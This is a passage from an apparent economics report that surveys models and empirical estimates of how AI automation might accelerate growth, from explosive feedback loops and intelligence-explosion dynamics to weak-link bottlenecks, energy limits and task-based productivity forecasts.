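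Korinek worked out the transition in more detail with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task that people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that progress in computing lets machines take on harder tasks over time. If there is a hardest task that people can do, machines eventually reach it. People and machines then add together in production, as in the equation above, so growth depends on how fast the economy accumulates machines, and wages fall to the cost of a machine that does the same work. If the range of tasks has no upper limit, and enough of them are very hard, people always have work to do and wages may rise forever. Whether the model reaches full automation therefore depends on assumptions about the tasks people do, and nobody has measured those tasks well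 enough to choose between the two cases.

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the speed of automation is set outside the model. In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), published in 2025, it depends on spending. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and better software based on the profits they expect from automation. The resulting computing and software determine which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers the economy can run. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Rapid expansion costs extra, because building many chip factories at once raises the price of each. Users can change the assumptions to compare scenarios for growth, but the model can't be used to tell which is right, because its results depend on the assumed amount of computing that full automation would require.

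### A network of research sectors

The economy-wide estimate of r is an average over fields that differ widely. Chips have improved far more easily than crops, and AI runs on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into sectors where progress in each speeds progress in the others. Better AI software makes AI workers more productive in all research, including research on chips. Better chips let the same money run more AI workers. Better technology in general raises output, and part of that output buys more chips.

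Davidson and colleagues describe a technological feedback loop, which runs between research sectors, and an economic one, which runs through output and investment. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. They use a matrix to record how strongly each sector's growth responds to each other sector. Growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much one round of feedback enlarges the next, exceeds one. The two loops can therefore sustain growth together even if each would die out alone.

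In a simplified version, the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on chips. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, so that 1 percent more AI labour raises the work done in each sector by f percent. The table shows how much AI labour eventually rises when work in one sector rises by 1 percent. The figure for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues, and the figure for software comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

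| Sector | Eventual rise in AI labour (percent) |
|---|---|
| AI software | 1.07 |
| Chips | 5 |
| Technology in general | 0.48 |
| Production of goods and services | 1 |
| Total | 7.55 |

The third figure is 0.32 divided by labour's two-thirds share of income, because higher output also funds more ordinary capital. An extra 1 percent of AI labour therefore leads to a further 7.55 × f percent, which exceeds 1 percent if f is above about 13 percent.

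Davidson and colleagues get the same threshold from their fuller model. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of tasks in every sector. In the fuller model, automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, compared with five times in the simplified version.

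The low threshold depends mostly on chips. If only the last two rows of the table counted, AI would have to do about 68 percent of tasks. If chips became as hard to improve as everything else, with an r of 0.32 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to about 35 percent. The estimate of 5 for chips comes from decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, and future gains may be harder to get.

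As automation spreads, growth rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that long-run growth doubles when AI does 8 percent of tasks and becomes explosive at 13 percent. In the simplified version of the model, growth doubles at about 7 percent and is five times as fast at 11 percent. These multiples apply to the rate that population growth would support in the long run, which is lower than today's 3 percent, so automating 8 percent of tasks would not be enough to raise world growth to 6 percent.

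Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all research on AI software and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors, starting from recent trends in AI progress. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified version, the total feedback in this case is 1.07 + 0.05 × 6.48, or 1.39, mostly from software. If r for software were below about 0.68 instead of 1.07, the total would be below one and there would be no singularity.

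Six years is short compared with the 61 that Roodman's estimates imply at 3 percent growth, mainly because AI software is already improving so fast. According to the column, the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. That is growth of 110 percent a year in logarithmic terms. At that rate, the earlier formula for the time to a singularity, T = 1 / (B × g₀), gives six years with a B of only 0.15, compared with 222 years for the same B at 3 percent growth.

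According to the column, this is an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, the slowly improving tasks that could hold back all the others. The 13 percent threshold also leaves them out. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth. Korinek, one of the four economists, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

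Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration on its own after AI has taken over AI research. It gives about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The software loop is the fastest, though, because a company can install better software on the chips it already has. Producing more chips requires new factories, which take years to build.

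### Faster growth without a singularity

The mathematics of these models makes infinite output look like the natural result of accelerating growth. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that it isn't. Most models assume that AI capability A improves at a rate proportional to A^r, where r is an exponent and not the returns to research. Any exponent above one then leads to a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the counterexample

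dA/dt = A × log A

Growth accelerates here too, but A stays finite at every date.

Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to use one AI system to build the next, shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first is twice as capable as the system before it, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. After three years, capability would be about two million times its starting level, but still finite. Training runs and experiments take time, so Ord expects the fastest phase to end when nobody can shorten them any further.

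Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real singularity. A hyperbola can still describe the early part of a process well, as an exponential curve describes the early growth of an animal population before food runs short. Adding a minimum generation time to a model could move a singularity that was six years away much further off. It matters much less for the ten-year test, which growth could pass at a small fraction of the speeds Ord considers.

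### How strong the AI research loop is now

Researchers have recently begun to measure the software loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from full automation of AI research, because fully automated research could still slow down if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. Their condition is:

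(return to research) × (effect of AI on research effort) × (effect of software on AI) > 1

The first term is r for AI software. The second is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. Each is a ratio of percentage changes.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the feedback loop is about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, though they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

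A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each round of improvement leads to another 60 percent as large, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the original improvement. AI software would then eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as it would from growth in researchers and computing alone. At 80 percent, the multiple would be five.

The data behind these estimates are poor. The return to research is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Published estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of developing an AI system. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply a return between 0.4 and 2.1, and a commonly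 used estimate of threefold growth implies a return of exactly 1. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they use to run AI as a researcher, and the figure for engineers' productivity depends on what engineers and their employers report.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, reaches a less settled answer with a model that separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI produces with a given amount of computing. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still need people would hold research back. If only capability improved, the same computing would be spread over more tasks, with no researchers added.

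Improvements in capability and efficiency have separate returns to research, and both returns must exceed one for progress to become self-sustaining. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that account for this uncertainty, progress becomes self-sustaining 49 percent of the time. That share is zero when efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth of the rates considered and 85 percent when it is in the fastest fifth.

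These results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, because the loop could be too weak now and strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong it is today, when people still do much of the research, while Tadepalli works out where recent rates of improvement would eventually lead if they continued. But Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing needed for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names both computing for experiments and training data as constraints that could slow software progress.

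A self-sustaining loop in AI research might not speed up the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. Computers can quickly check whether code runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times, but checking a new drug, a legal strategy or a way of running a hospital takes much longer. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving its own software while getting better at most other work only slowly. In the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' model, AI software could then grow explosively while the share of tasks that AI does in the rest of the economy stayed near zero, and output would hardly respond.

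## Bottlenecks and physical limits

In most models that predict explosive growth, cheap machine work can make up for the tasks machines still do badly, but this is impossible if every task is essential. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis still needs nurses, beds and clean sheets, and it can treat only as many patients as the scarcest of these allows. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

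### What infinite productivity would add

The simplest weak-link economy combines many tasks into output Y:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace less of another. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 2, output is 1. If Y₁ becomes infinite, output rises only to 2, because the second task still limits it.

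Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the gain from making any part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part accounts for a share s of output today:

new output / old output = (1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the gain in output, in percent.

| Part made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of output) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
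| Cognitive work (one third) | 11 | 19 | 50 | 238 |
| Half of all inputs | 19 | 35 | 100 | 700 |

Unlimited free software would therefore add about 2 percent to output if σ is one half, and less if σ is lower. For all cognitive work, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3 (they report 18). The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a gain of 19 percent from automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2. Its author is the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay on AI.

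The 19 percent gain is close to the one-time gain of about 20 percent that would meet the ten-year test if it came within a decade. If machines took over all cognitive work within ten years, and the American shares held for the whole world, average growth would rise from 3.1 to about 4.9 percent.

The formula also leaves out a large gain because it holds fixed the people and equipment at work on every other task. If all the workers whose jobs disappeared moved into the remaining physical work, its workforce would double and output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19, even without extra equipment. Few accountants could become electricians within a decade, so the gain from a change that fast would probably fall between those two figures.

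### The Baumol effect

Weak links also make growth fade over time. In the 1960s William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' wages must keep up with factory wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Sectors that improve quickly become relatively cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, which leaves growth more dependent on sectors that improve slowly. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now, so even a spectacular advance in farming would add little to growth today.

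Suppose half of the world economy became 10 percent more productive every year and the other half 1 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between their outputs (σ) were 0.3 and workers could move freely, growth would start at 5.4 percent. It would fall to 4.1 percent after ten years and 3.0 percent after twenty, even though productivity in each half kept growing at the same rate. Growth would average 4.7 percent over the first decade, which fails the ten-year test. Keeping growth up would require machines to keep taking over new tasks.

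### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti measured how far this had already happened in the American economy. In their accounting, a firm gains nothing at the moment it switches a task from people to machines, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since machines improve faster than people do:

TFP growth = baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

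In American private business between 1950 and 2023, baseline growth was about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share was 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 percent of that growth would have been lost.

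The accounting requires a date for when machines took over each task, and no such record exists. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in successive years. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". Their own check shows that if the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation would no longer clearly explain past growth.

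### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti project American output per person using a model in which ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

The first simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be without acceleration. If every country shared the extra half percentage point, world growth would rise from about 3 to 3.5 percent.

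In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth per person starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. With today's population growth, 4.2 percent per person in every country would already push world growth above five percent. But that starting rate is too high, since output per person in advanced economies grew by 1.6 percent in 2025.

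The results have changed between versions. In a February draft, Jones and Tonetti projected that people would be 19 percent richer by 2060 in the slow case, compared with 13 percent in the March version used here. In slides shown on 1 May, Jones put growth in the fast case at 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 percent at three successive dates, up from 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 percent in March. The slow case hardly changed between March and May.

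Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the total feedback from output through research and automation and back to output, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3 percent, the automation rate has to exceed 1.75 percent for that to happen. ChatGPT's estimate is 1.7 percent, so a small error in its dates could mean that Φ is above one for the American economy. Even then the explosion would be slow. In the computer-industry case Φ is about two, and the tasks done by people still hold growth back for decades.

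The slow case also relies on population growth of 1 percent a year, which supports a growth rate of 19 percent once the long transition is over. If population grew 0.2 percent a year, the long-run rate would be 3.8 percent.

### How strong are the weak links?

The slow result depends on σ being well below one. Most estimates measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of past studies with a mean of 0.3, a study that found 0.4 to 0.5, and another that found 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. But the outcome varies widely across this range. Infinitely productive cognitive work multiplies output by 1.19 if σ is 0.3 and by 2.6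 if it is 0.7.

Computers provide a second test. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing as chips improved. This is good evidence that σ was low for the work computers used to do, but weaker evidence about machines that might do nearly all of an office worker's job. A lasting rise in the share as firms pay for AI would count against a low σ.

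Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, thinks σ will soon stop mattering, because it holds growth back only while the weak links are human labour. He expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could not capture a recent change in the speed of automation. But the 30 percent forecast depends on human-level robots, which nobody has demonstrated, and it assumes that AI's progress on computer tasks will extend to physical ones. Driverless cars suggest that physical automation can be slow. Jones points out that teams raced them across the desert more than 20 years ago, in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

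The economic objections are stronger. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) mainly objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together. In practice, inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because that is most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that investors can add as they add machines. Including any of these three features would speed up growth, but Coey hasn't built a model with them, so it isn't clear by how much.

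High prices alone do not remove a bottleneck. Building costs have given American firms a reason to automate construction for decades, yet output per worker in construction was lower in 2020 than in 1970. No machine could do the varied work of a building site. AI might make one possible, but then the new capability, rather than high prices, would be the cause of faster growth, and the main uncertainty would be when it arrives.

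### If some tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti also ran their model assuming that machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Growth then can't explode, and it eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep.

This result matters much less for five percent growth than for explosive growth. In the slow simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years. If people must always do tasks that now make up 5 percent of output, and machines become infinitely good at the rest, the formula implies that output rises to 3.6 times its present level when the number of people in those jobs stays the same. That is enough for 26 years of five percent growth. If everyone who lost a job could move into those jobs, output would be nearly 50 times as large, enough for almost 80 years.

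Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them, even if a machine could do them perfectly. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and fans watch athletes partly because the athletes are human. Nobody has good figures for the share of spending on such tasks, and the share would grow through the Baumol effect as everything else became cheap. The calculation above suggests that the share would have to be very large, or workers would have to move into these jobs very slowly, to prevent a few decades of five percent growth.

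Checking the work of machines could be a bigger human bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling fast, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. A year-long engineering project is much harder to check. Firms may then use unverified work, which would raise measured output even though some of it is faulty. Junior staff also learn to check work by doing it, so automating their jobs could leave fewer experts later. The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can safely do the checking. If it could, even for routine work, this bottleneck would be much less severe.

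### How many researchers can work at once

Bottlenecks also limit research. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same AI could therefore transform software design but do much less for cancer treatment.

Even if AI did every research task, adding researchers might not keep speeding up progress. Growth models usually assume that each doubling of research effort speeds progress by the same proportion, no matter how many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine their results.

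His example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and later ones build on earlier ones. If each round of improvements took three months and raised productivity by at most 10 percent, productivity could not grow by more than 46 percent a year, even with a billion engineers.

Trammell extends the usual models with a technology for running research in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Growth after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, growth explodes as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it supports only steady exponential progress, research speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

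AI research faces two obstacles. The first is that training an AI system involves long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra chips can run more experiments but can't shorten any single one. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share every result immediately, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

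A limit on the pace of progress that ruled out 30 percent growth could easily allow five percent. Progress would reach that limit sooner in fields that depend on the physical world. A crop trial takes a growing season, and a new drug typically takes about eight years to go from its first test on people to approval in the United States.

### Energy and land

World output could grow by five percent a year for a decade without an extraordinary increase in energy use. Energy use per unit of output fell by roughly 2 percent a year in the 2010s. If that decline continued, five percent growth would require energy use to rise by about 2.9 percent a year, or a third over ten years. Energy use rose by more than 4 percent a year in the 1960s.

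Electricity for machine workers would be a heavier demand. A chip of the kind used to train many AI systems in 2023 does about 10^15 calculations a second, Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain, and needs about one kilowatt including cooling. Running one such chip for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take about 31,500 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the world generated in 2024. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a machine worker that needed ten times Carlsmith's figure would use ten times the electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024.

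Countries can build power stations quickly when they choose to. China tripled its electricity generation between 2000 and 2010, an increase of about 12 percent a year. Electricity supply would therefore be a much greater obstacle to 30 percent growth than to 5 percent growth.

Land can't be built, and how much it limits growth again depends on σ. Trammell and Korinek assume that other inputs can replace land fairly easily, and find that growth of 20 percent a year could continue even if land earns 5 percent of income. With σ at 0.3 and the same 5 percent share, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output to at most 3.6 times its present level. At 5 percent growth, output would reach that ceiling in 26 years. After that, it could grow only as fast as people found better ways to use land. Cereal yields per hectare have roughly tripled since 1961, or nearly 2 percent growth a year.

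### Regulation

Governments can hold back a technology that already works. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent now, partly because accidents led to stricter rules and longer construction times. AI could meet similar resistance from people who fear for their safety or their jobs, and licensing rules already reserve much medical and legal work for qualified people.

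Regulation can slow world growth even if it covers only part of the economy. If rules held growth to 1 percent a year in a fifth of the world economy, the rest would have to grow by 6 percent for the total to reach 5 percent. If they covered half, the rest would have to grow by 9 percent. Rules in only one country would have a smaller effect on the world, since firms could expand elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible, but they name the strength of regulation as one of the main reasons not to be confident that it will happen.

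### How long five percent could last

No economy can grow by five percent a year forever. At that rate, output would be 131 times as large after a century, about two million times as large after three centuries, and about 10^21 times as large after 1,000 years.

Energy sets a limit much sooner. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.9 percent a year, as in the calculation above, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 300 years. Heat would become a problem earlier unless the energy came from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. After about 140 years, waste heat from other energy sources would warm the planet almost as strongly as human activity, mainly greenhouse gas emissions, does now.

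Output could in principle grow without more energy if people spent ever more on things that need little of it, such as music or medical advice. Energy now costs roughly 8 percent of world output. If energy use and energy prices stayed constant while output grew by five percent a year for 300 years, a few hundred people on average incomes could buy the whole world's supply. The price of something everyone needs seems unlikely to stay so low relative to incomes. Five percent growth can therefore last only for decades or, at most, a few centuries.

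## Workplace experiments and the forecasts built on them

Models of automation give different results mostly because nobody knows how much work machines will be able to do. Some economists instead start with experiments that measure how much time AI already saves on particular tasks, and scale those savings up to the whole economy. Their forecasts for the next ten years range from less than 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Raising world growth from 3 to 5 percent would take about 2 extra points.

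### From a time saving to a growth forecast

The American economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how to add up small improvements. In a competitive economy, a fall in the cost of one activity raises TFP by the percentage fall times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping costs 5 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the country can do the same bookkeeping and free labour and equipment worth 0.5 percent of GDP for other uses. This result, known as Hulten's theorem, is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in cost also changes the activity's share.

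The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate what AI would add to American output in ten years:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

He started from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that rated how much of each task AI could do, and calculated that 20 percent of American work, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23 percent of that work, which leaves 4.6 percent. For the saving in labour cost he took 27 percent, and labour's share of cost in the affected industries is about 53 percent:

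0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Firms would also invest more, so Acemoglu put the gain in GDP at 0.93 to 1.56 percent, or at most 0.16 points a year.

He thought even this was too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. He assumed that up to 73 percent of the exposed work is easy in this sense and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest. These assumptions lower the TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

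The 27 percent is the average of just two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT needed 40 percent less time. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer-service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and the agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. Both studies used models from before 2024.

### Why the same formula gives different answers

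*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written by Alexander Arnon (2025) for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula and finds that AI would raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent comes from how the two economists interpreted Eloundou's ratings. Acemoglu left out a group of tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent, while Arnon counted them at 70 percent. Including them raises the exposed share of the economy from 20 to 40 percent, which on its own would raise Acemoglu's figure to 1.3 percent. Arnon also let savings grow over time but allowed for slow adoption. In his projection, AI adds 0.01 points to growth in 2025 and 0.2 points at its peak in 2032, after which the effect fades.

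The assumption that only 23 percent of exposed work is worth automating matters even more. It comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for custom systems. A general-purpose chatbot spreads its cost over far more tasks. If firms used AI for all the exposed work, Acemoglu's estimated gain would be 2.9 percent. With Arnon's 40 percent, it would be 5.8 percent, or nearly 0.6 points a year.

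OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They started with Acemoglu's method but worked sector by sector. According to slides published by the National Bank of Ukraine (2025), their approach adds purchases between industries, the Baumol effect, and scenarios for how widely and how fast firms adopt AI.

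Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year. With Acemoglu's cost savings, that would require AI to affect about 47 percent of the economy within ten years, instead of his 4.6 percent. They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it resembled electricity in the 1920s or computers in the late 1990s. This method avoids guessing about tasks, but it assumes that AI belongs among the most successful technologies of the past century.

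The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They assumed that AI would automate a quarter of all work. With Acemoglu's cost savings, that share gives a gain of only 3.6 percent over the decade, compared with their 15 percent. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions that AI replaces much more of the labour in each task, that displaced workers find other jobs, and that investment keeps up, as *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* partly explains.

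The ten years begin only once adoption is widespread, so the 1.5 points are not a forecast for the coming decade. In slides from Goldman Sachs (2023), the gain falls to 0.5 points if adoption takes 30 years, and it ranges from 0.3 to 2.9 points depending on how powerful AI becomes. The bank's economists also expected the net effect on GDP to be smaller than the gross effect, since AI may partly replace the fading gains from earlier innovations (The National, 2023). Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will raise growth by 0.4 points in the United States by 2034, 0.3 in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

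Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, used records of how people use Claude to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a post that compares Anthropic's method with Acemoglu's. Anthropic had Claude judge how long each task would have taken without help, and the average time saving was about 80 percent. With that saving, no discount for unprofitable tasks and Acemoglu's 20 percent exposure, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.53, or 8.5 percent over ten years, which is inside Anthropic's range. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, nobody timed the work, and the company has an interest in a high estimate.

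Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, bases his projections on firms' investment in software, data and other intangible assets rather than on task savings. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and 0.3 in Europe, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*. The estimates differ because the two regions' recent investment differs.

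The table compares each estimate with a two-point gap. Some estimates are for TFP and others for labour productivity or GDP. A gain in TFP usually raises GDP by about one and a half times as much once firms add equipment.

| Estimate | Assumption that matters most | Extra growth (points a year) | Share of the two-point gap (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, TFP | 4.6 percent of work affected | 0.07 | 3 |
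| Arnon, TFP and GDP | 40 percent of work exposed | 0.15 | 8 |
| Goldman Sachs, US forecast for 2034 | Gradual adoption | 0.4 | 20 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, TFP | Range of adoption speeds | 0.3–0.9 | 15–45 |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Higher inputs throughout | 0.68 | 34 |
| Aghion and Bunel, analogy | AI resembles electricity or computers | 0.8–1.3 | 40–65 |
| Haskel, US labour productivity | Investment in intangibles continues | up to 1 | up to 50 |
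| Anthropic, labour productivity | 80 percent time saving | 0.7–1.8 | 35–90 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, labour productivity | A quarter of work automated | 1.5 | 75 |

None of these estimated gains is large enough to close the gap, and most are for the United States. The gain in world growth would be smaller, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs and adopt the technology later. Goldman expects a gain of 0.2 percentage points in the more advanced emerging economies. Even if every emerging economy gained that much, Goldman's forecasts would add only about 0.25 points to world growth.

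The formula can also be used to calculate how much AI would have to cut labour costs to meet the ten-year test. The extra 20 percent of output that the test requires means a TFP gain of about 13 percent if investment keeps up. If AI affected 40 percent of work in every country, it would have to cut labour costs on that work by about 60 percent within the decade. That is more than twice the saving Acemoglu assumed, on nearly nine times as much work.

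### What happened when programmers used AI

These forecasts rely on old estimates of task savings, and AI has improved most at writing software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for approval) from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

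Not all of that came from AI. Developers started using it at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46 percent increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate was not statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the true effect remains uncertain.

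The extra code seems to have been real work. The typical pull request became larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month. A forecast should subtract such spending from the value of the labour saved. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

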